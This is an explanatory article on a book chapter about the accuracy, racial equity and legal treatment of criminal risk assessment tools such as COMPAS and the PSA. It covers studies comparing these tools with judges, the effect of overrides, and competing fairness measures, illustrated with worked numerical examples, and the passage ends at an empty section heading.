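# Sharad Goel on the accuracy, equity and legality of criminal risk assessment

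## The chapter and the tools it examines

*The accuracy, equity, and jurisprudence of criminal risk assessment* (2021) is a book chapter by Sharad Goel, Ravi Shroff, Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Slobogin. It examines risk assessment instruments, the statistical tools that American courts and prisons use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime or miss a court date. Most are fairly simple scored checklists. An official enters information such as a person's age, criminal record and current charge, and the tool returns a category such as low, medium or high, which stands for a probability. The chapter conditionally defends these tools against their best-known critics and faults the courts for asking too little of the tools.

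The four come from different fields. Goel, now at Harvard Kennedy School, is a computational social scientist who applies statistics and computer science to public policy. Shroff works in applied statistics at New York University. Skeem is a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies violence and reoffending, and Slobogin teaches criminal law at Vanderbilt University. They do not say who wrote which part, so readers can safely attribute a claim in the chapter to Goel in particular only if it also appears in Goel's other work.

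The text circulated for more than two years before it appeared in print. A criminal law professors' blog posted the abstract on 22 January 2019 as *Goel et al. on Criminal Risk Assessment* (2019). Edward Elgar published the chapter on 11 May 2021, on pages 9 to 28 of the *Research Handbook on Big Data Law* (2021), edited by Roland Vogl. The published version draws on work from 2020, so articles that cite a 2018 or 2019 working paper refer to an earlier text.

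Goel and his coauthors hold that a well-built statistical tool predicts reoffending more accurately than an unaided judge. They argue that the popular mathematical tests of fairness, such as equal error rates for black and white defendants, are poor guides to whether a tool discriminates. They also criticize courts for ruling on these tools without working out what must be proved about a tool before it may influence a sentence or a detention.

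The chapter responds to four criticisms of risk assessment tools: that they are no more accurate than human judgment, that they are racially biased, that outsiders cannot see how they work, and that putting a number on a person is dehumanizing. Two events in 2016 had brought these criticisms to a wide audience. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool, was biased against black defendants. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as the scores came with warnings.

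Data can settle only some of these questions, such as whether a formula predicts more accurately than a judge. Whether a formula is biased depends partly on how bias is defined, so people who agree on every number can still disagree about it. Opacity is largely the vendor's choice, since some developers publish their scoring rules and others do not. The charge of dehumanization would apply even to a perfectly accurate tool, because the objection is to treating someone as a member of a statistical group at all.

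Much of the chapter draws on its authors' separate work. The equity part follows papers on the mathematics of fairness that Goel wrote with the computer scientist Sam Corbett-Davies and others. The legal part follows Slobogin's law review article *Principles of Risk Assessment*, which is built on the requirements of fit (the evidence must address the legal question), validity and fairness. Slobogin (2021) later defended risk tools as part of a case for sending fewer people to prison, and expanded that case into a book, *Just Algorithms*. Agreement between the chapter and these works is therefore not independent support for either.

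### Clinical and actuarial prediction

Officials were forecasting crime long before they had tools for it. A judge setting bail or a board considering parole relied on a mental health professional's opinion, a probation officer's assessment or intuition, and in many places they still do. This is called clinical prediction, in which a person combines the information in their head without a fixed formula. The term is a little misleading because it covers a judge's hunch as well as a doctor's diagnosis. Actuarial prediction uses a fixed formula derived from past cases, much as an insurer prices a policy from the claims of similar drivers.

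Risk assessment instruments can be used at several points in a criminal case. The first is shortly after arrest, when a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what terms. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is used at this stage. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, it estimates how likely a defendant is, while released, to fail to appear in court, to be arrested again, and to be arrested for a new violent crime. After a conviction, a judge may consider a risk score when choosing the sentence. Prison officials use scores to set security levels and assign people to programs, and parole boards use them to decide whom to release. The First Step Act of 2018 extended this practice to federal prisons. Its tool, PATTERN, estimates each prisoner's risk of reoffending and helps determine who is eligible for a shorter term.

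Officials need different predictions at different stages. A bail judge is concerned with the months before trial, while a sentencing judge may have to think years ahead, about someone who will be older on release. Some instruments also address risk management, which means identifying the treatment or supervision that would lower a person's risk. This requires information, such as drug use and employment, that a bail tool can ignore. At every stage, officials can generally decide how much weight to give the score.

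### The four steps of an assessment

Any risk assessment, whether by a person or a formula, involves four steps: choosing the risk factors, scoring each one for the individual, combining the scores, and giving a final estimate of risk.

Developers choose factors mostly by checking candidates against past outcomes; the PSA's developers tested hundreds. They need rules for scoring the factors, because it is not obvious whether, say, a dismissed charge counts as part of a criminal record. To combine the factors, they often use logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds the weight for each factor that best fits the outcomes of past cases. They can then round the weights to whole numbers so that a clerk can add them up. Finally, they attach a probability or a label to the total.

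An invented county uses a four-factor tool for bail decisions. A defendant gets 2 points for being under 23, 1 point for one or two prior convictions (2 for three or more), 1 for missing a court date in the past two years, and 1 for another pending charge. Totals run from 0 to 6. To find out what the totals mean, the county applies the same rules to 1,000 people it released in earlier years and counts how many the police arrested again within a year.

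| Risk group | Points | People released | Arrested again within a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–1 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Medium | 2–3 | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| High | 4–6 | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Everyone | 0–6 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

A man of 21 comes before the court with one prior conviction, one recent missed court date and nothing else pending. He scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which puts him in the high group. From this the county knows only that 45 percent of past defendants in his group had a new arrest within the year, so more than half of the "high risk" group did not. The percentages come from the data, but a person chose the cutoffs and names for the groups. A county could use five groups or gentler names without changing any of the predictions.

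The bottom row gives the base rate, which is the share of a group that reoffends within the period studied. Here it is 20 percent. Rearrest is used as a proxy for reoffending, which causes problems when police arrest some groups more readily than others. The base rate also depends on what is counted and for how long. It would be higher if people were followed for three years, and much lower if only violent arrests were counted. "Percent correct" is a misleading measure of a tool because someone with no skill could predict that none of the 1,000 people would be rearrested and be right 800 times.

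The table also may not be accurate in another county. If that county's base rate is 10 percent, a score of 4 points there will probably mean a risk well below 45 percent, even if the same factors matter in both places. *Efficiency vs. Equity* (Atkinson and Casagrande, 2026), a review of 56 studies of American risk tools, lists the need to adjust tools to local populations among researchers' concerns.

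### How much the tool decides

Instruments differ in how many of the four steps they fix in advance.

| Approach | Choice of factors | Scoring | Combination | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided clinical prediction | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Structured professional judgment (HCR-20) | Fixed | Fixed | Open | Open |
| Tools that permit overrides (LSI, COMPAS) | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Adjustable |
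| Fully actuarial tools (PSA) | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

The assessor's only task with a fully actuarial tool is to get the facts right. The PSA assigns published points to nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and history, so two clerks with the same file should arrive at the same scores. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*.

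The Level of Service Inventory, or LSI, is a family of questionnaires that correctional agencies use largely to plan treatment and supervision. The revised version, the LSI-R, has 54 items covering work, family, friends and drug use as well as criminal record. The assessor adds up the items to get a risk level, but may then override it, changing the level on professional grounds. In the invented county, an officer allowed to do this could move the young man from high to medium after learning that he had missed court because he was in hospital. This seems sensible in a single case, but checking whether overrides improve predictions in general requires counting outcomes over thousands of cases.

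Structured professional judgment leaves more to the evaluator. The HCR-20, a guide for assessing the risk of violence, lists twenty factors: ten about the person's history, five about their present mental state and five about the circumstances they are likely to face. The evaluator must rate every factor by set rules, then weigh the ratings without a formula and judge the risk to be low, moderate or high. Two evaluators could therefore agree on all twenty ratings and still disagree about the level of risk.

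None of these designs determines what the judge decides. A judge can release a defendant whom the tool puts in the high-risk group or detain one in the low-risk group, and the table of steps has no column for that choice. A study of how well a tool predicts therefore differs from a study of what happens in a courthouse that starts using it. Some people on both sides of the argument confuse the two.

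### COMPAS

The public argument centres on a tool called COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now part of equivant, created the software in 1998 to manage cases as well as predict behaviour. The company originally meant it for planning rehabilitation, but judges later began using it at sentencing. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted it statewide in 2012, and agencies in New York, California and Broward County, Florida, have also used it.

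COMPAS has separate scales for misconduct before trial, for reoffending in general and for violent reoffending. The violent scale is a weighted sum:

score = − w₁ × (current age) − w₂ × (age at first arrest) + w₃ × (history of violence) + w₄ × (vocational and educational problems) + w₅ × (history of noncompliance)

The minus signs mean that a person's score is lower the older they are now and the older they were at first arrest. Northpointe set each weight (w) according to how strongly, in its own study data, the item was associated with later offences against people. The company has described these ingredients in a guide for practitioners but treats its algorithms as trade secrets. That commercial decision makes the tool opaque, although its arithmetic is of the same general kind as the invented county's points.

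Researchers study COMPAS more than its place among the tools justifies. Of the 56 studies that Atkinson and Casagrande reviewed, 37 discussed COMPAS, 19 discussed the PSA, and 11 discussed the LSI or its revised version. Thirty-six used the Broward County data on COMPAS as evidence for or against bias. Those data are more than a decade old and come from a single county, so they offer limited support for conclusions about risk assessment in general.

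### How widely agencies use the tools

In *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, a RAND study for the Council on Criminal Justice, Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) call risk assessment and prediction the most mature and widely deployed class of algorithms in the criminal justice system, but say that comprehensive data on adoption remain limited. Georgetown University's *Technology & Justice* describes a project to build a tracker of such tools, on the grounds that no central resource documents how agencies use them.

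CSG Justice Center's *Advancing Fairness and Transparency*, a set of national guidelines, reports that criminal justice agencies in all 50 states, the territories and the District of Columbia use risk and needs assessments for convicted people in prison, on probation or on parole. It adds that policy on how to use them is inconsistent and sometimes missing. These findings don't show how many people receive a score or how often the scores make a difference.

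The use of risk assessment tools in bail decisions is patchier, because counties often choose for themselves. Green reports in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that 25 percent of people in the United States lived somewhere with a pretrial tool in 2017, up from 10 percent four years earlier. There is no more recent national figure. In California, the Center for Effective Public Policy (2025) counted at least 35 of the 58 counties using the PSA and two more adopting it.

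States agree little on which instrument to use, and many develop their own from data that outsiders cannot get. Warren and colleagues class these tools as artificial intelligence under a deliberately broad definition, and they acknowledge that others dispute the label. Atkinson and Casagrande wrongly attribute the PSA to the federal government, but their survey of methods is useful. They found no study claiming that courts use deep learning, the technique behind modern chatbots, to assess risk. Most of the instruments rest on relatively simple models, and logistic regression appears most often in the studies.

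## Accuracy: do the tools predict better than people?

The chapter argues that formulas predict as well as people or better in many fields, and that they beat judges and other justice professionals at predicting reoffending. It also argues that when a professional overrides a tool's rating, the new rating tends to predict worse than the original. If these claims are right, a court that wants accurate forecasts should use a tool and not override its ratings.

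### Formulas against clinical judgment

The authors base the general claim on decades of psychological research that compared clinicians with formulas. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, pooled 41 such studies and found that formulas were about 13 percent more accurate. They judged the formulas clearly superior at predicting violence and other crime. One likely reason is that a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, while a clinician may not.

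Most of the people in those studies were mental health practitioners, and many of the predictions had nothing to do with crime. A newer meta-analysis by Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, fits the question better. It included only studies that tested a tool directly against unstructured judgment, 31 in all, covering 45,673 risk judgments. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, even after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies. Because the comparison was with unstructured judgment, it doesn't show that a total score beats an evaluator who works through a guide such as the HCR-20.

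### Judges, and the outcomes nobody sees

Gottfredson's study of 962 felony cases set judges' own predictions beside a statistical one. The statistical prediction had an effect size, or d, of .90, and the judges' predictions had one of .54. The effect size measures how far a prediction separates two groups:

d = (average predicted risk of people who reoffended − average predicted risk of people who did not) ÷ standard deviation of the predictions

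A d of zero means no separation. Many studies of risk tools instead report the AUC, which is easier to picture. It is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented county's three risk groups have an AUC of about 0.70, counting a tie as half. If predictions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, Gottfredson's figures convert to AUCs of about 0.74 for the formula and 0.65 for the judges, both better than guessing.

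Bail decisions are harder to study because the judge's decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. If a judge detains a man before trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court, so researchers can't check the judge's decision or a formula that would have released him. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around the lack of outcomes for jailed defendants by using differences between judges in New York City. Courts there assign cases to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and used an algorithm to choose the riskiest of them to detain until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. They then compared the algorithm's extra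 detentions with the strict judge's. In their simulations, the algorithm could cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime, or cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without increasing jailing. "Crime" in the main analysis meant failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider.

That algorithm was a machine-learning model far more complex than the checklists courts use. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung and colleagues (2017), including Goel and Shroff, tested a simpler bail rule that adds up points for just two facts, the defendant's age and record of missed court dates. It outperformed judges and did about as well as a complex model that used every available fact. To estimate what detained people would have done if released, the team looked at released people with similar records. This works only if the file contains all the important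 information the judge had, so they also calculated how much missing information could change the result. The same method of building simple rules did well on 22 other prediction problems.

These results can hold even if some judges are good at prediction. Ashesh Rambachan estimated in 2024 that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Many judges could still predict quite well under that estimate.

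### Overrides

The case for letting professionals override a tool goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may correctly predict that a man will go to the cinema every week, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. This argument supports overrides by officials only if they can tell such decisive facts from ones that merely feel important.

On the evidence so far, people mostly can't improve a tool's predictions by overriding its scores. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, studied 3,646 cases assessed with the LS/CMI, a successor to the LSI-R, and found that overrides made its predictions worse. Frechette and Lussier (2021), in *Betting Against the Odds*, describe a larger study of a related tool, with 38,689 people, in which the tool's score had an AUC of 0.740 and the override had an AUC of 0.456, slightly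 worse than guessing. They also mention a study that found an improvement, but it included only 19 overrides.

Part of the trouble is that officers use overrides mainly to raise the risk level, often for particular kinds of offender. In one study that Frechette and Lussier cite, officers overrode the tool for half of the people convicted of sex offences, almost always upward. Based on their own data on 15,744 people sentenced in Quebec, Frechette and Lussier think officers override the tool when the predicted risk doesn't match the supervision the officers believe a person needs. Such an override can be a poor forecast but still a defensible decision about supervision. In that case, it would be better to leave the score alone and record the reason for closer supervision separately.

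Most judges seem to have the same difficulty. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) used differences between bail judges to estimate how well they did when they overrode an algorithm. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, apparently because they made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. A blanket ban on overrides would prevent these judges from improving on the algorithm, but a court would have to identify them before it could allow only them to override it.

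### Laypeople against COMPAS

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) is the best-known challenge to the claim that the tools predict better than people. Dressel and Farid paid 400 people online to read short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County and predict whether each would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave each defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. This made it hard to see why courts should buy a commercial tool that untrained people could nearly match.

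Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and prior convictions did as well as COMPAS. This casts doubt on the need for COMPAS's long questionnaire, but it tends to support the chapter's general view, since the simpler method is also a formula.

The chapter argues that the experiment made prediction easier than it is in court. Participants saw a short list of strong predictors, without the distracting details of a real case file. After each answer, they learned whether they were right, which judges almost never do. And nearly half of the defendants had reoffended, so people who tend to overestimate risk lost little accuracy by doing so.

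Goel and Skeem then helped test these replies in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected 32,250 predictions from 645 online participants, using four sets of real cases. They randomly chose who would get feedback and, in two sets drawn from people assessed with the LSI-R, who would see ten more risk factors, such as employment and drinking. Participants gave probabilities, and the researchers counted anything above 50 percent as a prediction of reoffending.

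The two COMPAS sets contain the same 1,000 defendants and differ only in what participants had to predict. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The last row shows the score for predicting that nobody would be arrested again.

| Who or what predicted | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
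| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own formula | 68% | 89% |
| "Nobody" | 52% | 89% |

The left column shows the same result Dressel and Farid found. In the right column, people were much less accurate than COMPAS, especially without feedback. They kept predicting violent rearrest too often, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare it was. But COMPAS's 89 percent accuracy was no better than if it had predicted that nobody would be rearrested for a violent crime.

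Rankings are more informative here. In the LSI-R set with the lower base rate, Lin and colleagues measured what share of the people who later returned to prison were in the half that each predictor rated riskiest. Picking at random would identify 50 percent of them. Participants who had seen the extra facts but got no feedback identified 58 percent, the LSI-R 74 percent and the researchers' formula 80 percent.

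Participants did about as well with the extra facts as without them, while the formula improved. With only the short list of facts, people and formulas ranked defendants about equally well. Dressel and Farid's finding therefore still holds where age and criminal record are nearly all that matters, which may describe a good deal of bail work. Feedback improved participants' accuracy largely by correcting their overprediction. A court could give judges similar feedback by recording their estimates and later telling them what happened, though Lin and colleagues expect that teaching judges to rank people better would be harder.

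None of the participants was a judge, so the experiment did not test whether experience helps judges predict or whether a file full of irrelevant detail hinders them. Two of the people who wrote the chapter also helped run the experiment, so it is a fair but not independent test of their replies.

### Rare violence

A tool can predict better than people and still be wrong about most of the people it flags as dangerous. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* (2023) argues that simply calling modern instruments more accurate than clinicians is too optimistic. Clinical predictions of dangerousness lost credibility in the 1970s and 1980s because clinicians wrongly called so many people dangerous, and a better formula doesn't necessarily solve that problem.

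Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out how good a formula would have to be. The likelihood ratio, or LR, is how many times more often a tool flags people who go on to offend than people who don't. If π is the base rate and a "high risk" flag is to be right at least a share α of the time, then

LR ≥ [α ÷ (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) ÷ π]

In the invented county, the high-risk group contains 90 of the 200 people who were rearrested (45 percent) and 110 of the 800 who were not (13.75 percent), so the likelihood ratio is about 3.3. With a base rate of 20 percent, 45 percent of the people flagged as high-risk were rearrested. Suppose the county wants to predict violent felony arrests, which happen in 3 percent of cases, and has a flag with the same likelihood ratio. About 9 percent of the people it flagged would be arrested for a violent felony.

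At a 3 percent base rate, a tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of the people it flags to be arrested for violence. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of roughly 2 to 6. Even at 6, only about 16 percent of flagged people would be arrested for violence, so a court would have to detain about six of them to prevent one such arrest. Rescaling the scores can't help, because it leaves people in the same order.

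This problem is arithmetical and affects judges as much as tools, so it doesn't count against the chapter's claim that tools predict better. But it limits what anyone can do with the prediction. Pollanen borrows the 50 percent mark from the civil standard of proof and doesn't claim that detention law requires it. Someone could accept the whole calculation and still think a 16 percent chance of serious violence justifies detention. The problem also affects low-risk ratings much less, since the great majority of people given one will not be arrested for violence.

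### What judges do with the scores

A better forecast can improve decisions only if it changes some of them in the right direction. The algorithm made the decisions in the simulations of New York bail, but judges make them in court, and *Loomis* forbids treating a score as determinative at sentencing.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool that the state had introduced in 2020. Pruss interviewed 23 people in the state's courts and sentencing system, 15 of them judges. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had reduced the tool's display to a small box with no score, only a recommendation to seek "Additional Information" about low-risk and high-risk defendants. The commission's own analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentences. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed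 to take part, but they were probably more interested in risk assessment than most judges.

Other judges follow the tool selectively. Pruss describes a study in Kentucky, where judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. Releases didn't rise overall, and the racial gap in releases grew. In Virginia, following the state's tool faithfully would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges prevented some of the increase by departing from it.

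New Jersey detained far fewer people before trial after it adopted a tool in 2017, but statewide trends like this can't show whether the scores help. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that tools are often introduced alongside other reforms, which makes their own effect hard to isolate. To measure that effect, researchers need to randomly assign whether judges see the score in each case.

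Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. It covered 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the PSA and its recommendation in a random half of cases. Random assignment also makes it possible to compare mistakes despite the missing outcomes. In a made-up example, 1,000 cases go to each half. Without scores, the judge releases 700 people without bail, of whom 120 offend and 580 don't. With scores, the judge releases 720, of whom 115 offend and 605 don't. A mistake is either releasing someone who offends or requiring bail from someone who wouldn't have offended. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But if N people in each half wouldn't offend when released, the judge wrongly required bail from N − 580 of them without scores and N − 605 with scores. Adding the people who offended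 after release gives N − 460 mistakes without scores and N − 490 with scores. Random assignment makes N about the same in both halves, so it cancels out, and the scores prevented about 30 mistakes.

In the real trial, they prevented none that the researchers could detect. The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but was no more accurate. The researchers also estimated that replacing the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, particularly for non-white defendants. The data were interim, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method.

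This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that tools predict better than judges, because the trial tested a recommendation, which depends on more than a forecast. Each county decides which PSA scores should lead to cash bail. A tool may rank defendants well and still recommend too much bail because local officials set the cutoff low.

A larger trial in Utah supports this reading. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges worked from paper files without a hearing. Here the judges were harsher than the tool. They required cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7 percent of all cases when they didn't see the PSA, and in 46.1 percent when they did. With the PSA, the share of people they released without cash bail rose from about 18 to 24 percent. The tool also seems to have captured differences in risk that the judges missed.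 Among people released by judges who had not seen the PSA, police rearrested 9.8 percent of those the tool recommended releasing and 17.4 percent of the others.

Whether the extra releases were an improvement depends partly on how bail would change what defendants do, which risk scores such as the PSA's don't measure. Cash bail might keep one high-risk defendant out of trouble, make no difference to another, and push a third towards crime, perhaps by making him lose his job. Imai and colleagues therefore compared decisions with and without the PSA under many different assumptions about how harmful crime, cash bail and requiring bail from someone who didn't need it were. The answer depended on those assumptions. The more harm they attributed to cash bail itself, the wider the range of assumptions under which judges did better with the scores.

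## Equity: biased data and the measures of fairness

The charge that risk tools discriminate rests largely on the false positive rate, which is the share of people rated high risk among those who do not reoffend. Angwin and colleagues found that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants in Broward County at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The chapter gives the figures as 31 percent for black defendants and 15 percent for white defendants, counting both medium and high scores as flags. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to the original article, reports 45 and 23 percent when any new arrest counts as reoffending, and 38 and 18 percent when only violent arrests count. The rates vary with what is counted, but the rate for black defendants is about twice the rate for white defendants in each case.

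COMPAS made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants. Among defendants who reoffended, it had given low-risk ratings to 48 percent of the white defendants and 28 percent of the black defendants.

Northpointe responded with a different measure, the share of people flagged by COMPAS who went on to reoffend. In ProPublica's own tables, that share is 63 percent for black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, so a flag indicated nearly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Green describes the dispute as one between two definitions of fairness.

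The journalists made an error in building their dataset, but correcting it vindicates neither side. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the error raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. It barely changed the false positive rates but distorted the share of flagged people who reoffended, the kind of figure Northpointe's defence relies on.

### Why accurate scores give unequal error rates

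The chapter replies to ProPublica that a group's false positive rate rises with its base rate, even when a tool estimates everyone's risk correctly. Suppose every person has either a 20 or a 60 percent chance of reoffending. A tool estimates each chance exactly and flags anyone above 50 percent. Group A has 50 people at each level, and group B has 80 at the lower level and 20 at the higher.

| | Group A | Group B |
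|---|---|---|
| Flagged (60% risk) | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged (20% risk) | 50 | 80 |
| Not flagged, and do not reoffend | 40 | 64 |
| Everyone who does not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 = 33% | 8 of 72 = 11% |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |

The tool has no racial bias in any ordinary sense, because it gives everyone the correct number and applies the same cut-off to both groups. Yet its false positive rate is three times as high in group A. A little algebra shows where the gap comes from:

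false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × s

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. In both groups v is 60 percent. Group A has a higher p, and it has a higher s because a larger share of its reoffenders come from the 60 percent level. If two groups have the same v but different base rates, their false positive rates can match only if the tool flags a smaller share of reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate.

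Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved general results of this kind, and many researchers concluded that society must sacrifice one good kind of fairness to get another. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) disagree in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They see the proofs mainly as conflicts between measures that were poor guides to begin with. They criticize classification parity, the rule that error rates must be equal across groups. They argue that a court discriminates when it sets a stricter cut-off for one group than for another, but error rates also average in people who are nowhere near the cut-off.

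In one of their examples, the police start arresting people from group A for minor drug offences and bring in 50 more, each with a 20 percent risk of reoffending. The court flags none of them. Forty of the 50 will not reoffend, so the number of people in the group who don't reoffend rises from 60 to 100, and the group's false positive rate falls from 33 to 20 percent. By this measure the court has become much fairer to group A, even though the only change is the additional arrests.

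In Broward County, police rearrested about 21 percent of black defendants for violent offences, compared with 12 percent of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helped produce such differences, but they think it is misleading to call a tool unfair for reflecting them accurately. That argument holds only if the arrest figures are roughly right.

### What equal error rates would cost

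A court could close the gap in the example in two ways. It could flag 20 low-risk people in group B, 16 of whom would not reoffend, raising that group's false positive rate to 33 percent. Or it could stop flagging about 33 high-risk people in group A, 20 of whom would reoffend.

With real scores, separate cut-offs have the same effect. The chapter illustrates this with a COMPAS cut-off of 6 for black defendants and 4 for white defendants. A white defendant who scored 5 would then go to jail, while a black defendant with the same score would go home.

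Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how fairness constraints would affect detention and violent crime in Broward County. They built their own risk model for 3,377 defendants and compared several policies, each detaining 30 percent of them. To equalize false positive rates, the county would have to fill 14 percent of its detention places with people whom a single risk cut-off would have released. It would release an equal number of riskier people, and violent crime by released defendants would rise by about 7 percent. Detaining black and white defendants at equal rates would give 17 percent of places to lower-risk people and raise violent crime by 9 percent. The study measured violent crime by arrests for violent offences within two years, so whatever is wrong with arrest data also affects these estimates.

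A third way to equalize the rates is to make the tool worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel took risk estimates for black defendants with an AUC of 0.76 and replaced the scores of some low-risk and high-risk people with their average. The false positive rates became equal once the AUC had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing. This undercuts the common argument that requiring parity would push developers to collect better information about the group with the higher error rate.

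But a defender of equal error rates can accept all of these numbers. A judge wants to know how likely a flagged person is to reoffend, and among defendants flagged by COMPAS that likelihood was similar for both races. A defendant who would not reoffend is more concerned with his chance of being locked up anyway, which is 33 percent in group A and 11 percent in group B, and he is not to blame for his group's base rate. ProPublica also found that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age, sex, record and later behaviour. COMPAS doesn't use race, so the difference presumably comes from other answers on its questionnaire. ProPublica's regression can't show whether those answers help to predict crime or mostly track race.

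The chapter's reply to the charge of a double standard is good, since a single cut-off treats people with the same risk alike. Its reply to the man in group A, who still bears more than his share of the court's mistakes, is weaker. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that, without separate cut-offs, a court could reduce such mistakes by gathering better data or raising the cut-off for everyone, or make them less harmful by supervising risky defendants in the community, though none of these steps guarantees equal error rates.

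Goel's later work is a bit more open to the case for parity. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes people who value a fairness rule for its own sake from people who value it for its results, and treats both positions as defensible in principle. Its evidence that parity can hurt the groups it is supposed to protect is a strong argument against parity for people who care about results, but it won't persuade people who think equal error rates are owed whatever the results.

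### Calibration and the threshold rule

Northpointe and those who side with it prefer to test fairness by calibration, which means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. COMPAS is fairly well calibrated by race. In Broward County, 60 percent of white defendants who scored 7 reoffended, as did 61 percent of black defendants with the same score.

Calibration is useful because a score that means different things for different groups is hard to interpret. But calibrated scores can easily be used to discriminate. A bank that wants to refuse loans to black applicants, who mostly live in areas where many borrowers default, could score everyone by postcode alone and ignore their income and credit history. If black and white borrowers within each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, even though the bank turns away many black applicants who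 would have repaid. American lenders did something close to this for decades, a practice called redlining.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe the reverse trick in a bail example. A court detains anyone with a risk above 30 percent, and 20 percent of defendants of each race reoffend. For black defendants, the court uses a detailed tool that sorts them into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, and it detains the 40 percent group. For white defendants, it ignores the details and gives everyone a score of 20 percent, so it detains nobody. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for all. The researchers found no evidence that any developer had done this on purpose, but a careless one could produce the same result by leaving out useful facts. To detect this, an auditor has to examine how the tool works as well as its scores and outcomes.

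In place of these tests, Goel and his coauthors favour the threshold rule: estimate each person's risk as well as possible, then apply one cut-off to everyone. The case for it is a short calculation. Let c be the cost of detaining someone, b the benefit of preventing a crime, and r the person's risk. Detention prevents a crime with probability r, so it is worthwhile when

r × b ≥ c, or r ≥ c ÷ b

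If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the cut-off for detention is a 25 percent risk of violent crime. Any other policy that detains as many people must jail someone less risky and release someone more risky. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that victims of violence usually know their attackers, so the benefits of detaining a dangerous person go largely to that person's own community. A more lenient cut-off for black defendants could therefore make black neighbourhoods less safe.

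The calculation gives a single cut-off only if c and b are the same for everybody, and they may not be. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite Aziz Huq, a legal scholar and coauthor of the 2017 paper, for the possibility that jailing black defendants does more social damage than jailing white defendants. If it did twice as much damage, the same formula would set their cut-off at 50 percent instead of 25. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede this, and they give the less contentious example of a single parent, whose detention also harms the children. People who want different cut-offs can therefore accept the threshold rule and argue that the costs differ. Nobody in this debate has measured those costs well enough to settle the question.

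### Biased labels and unrepresentative samples

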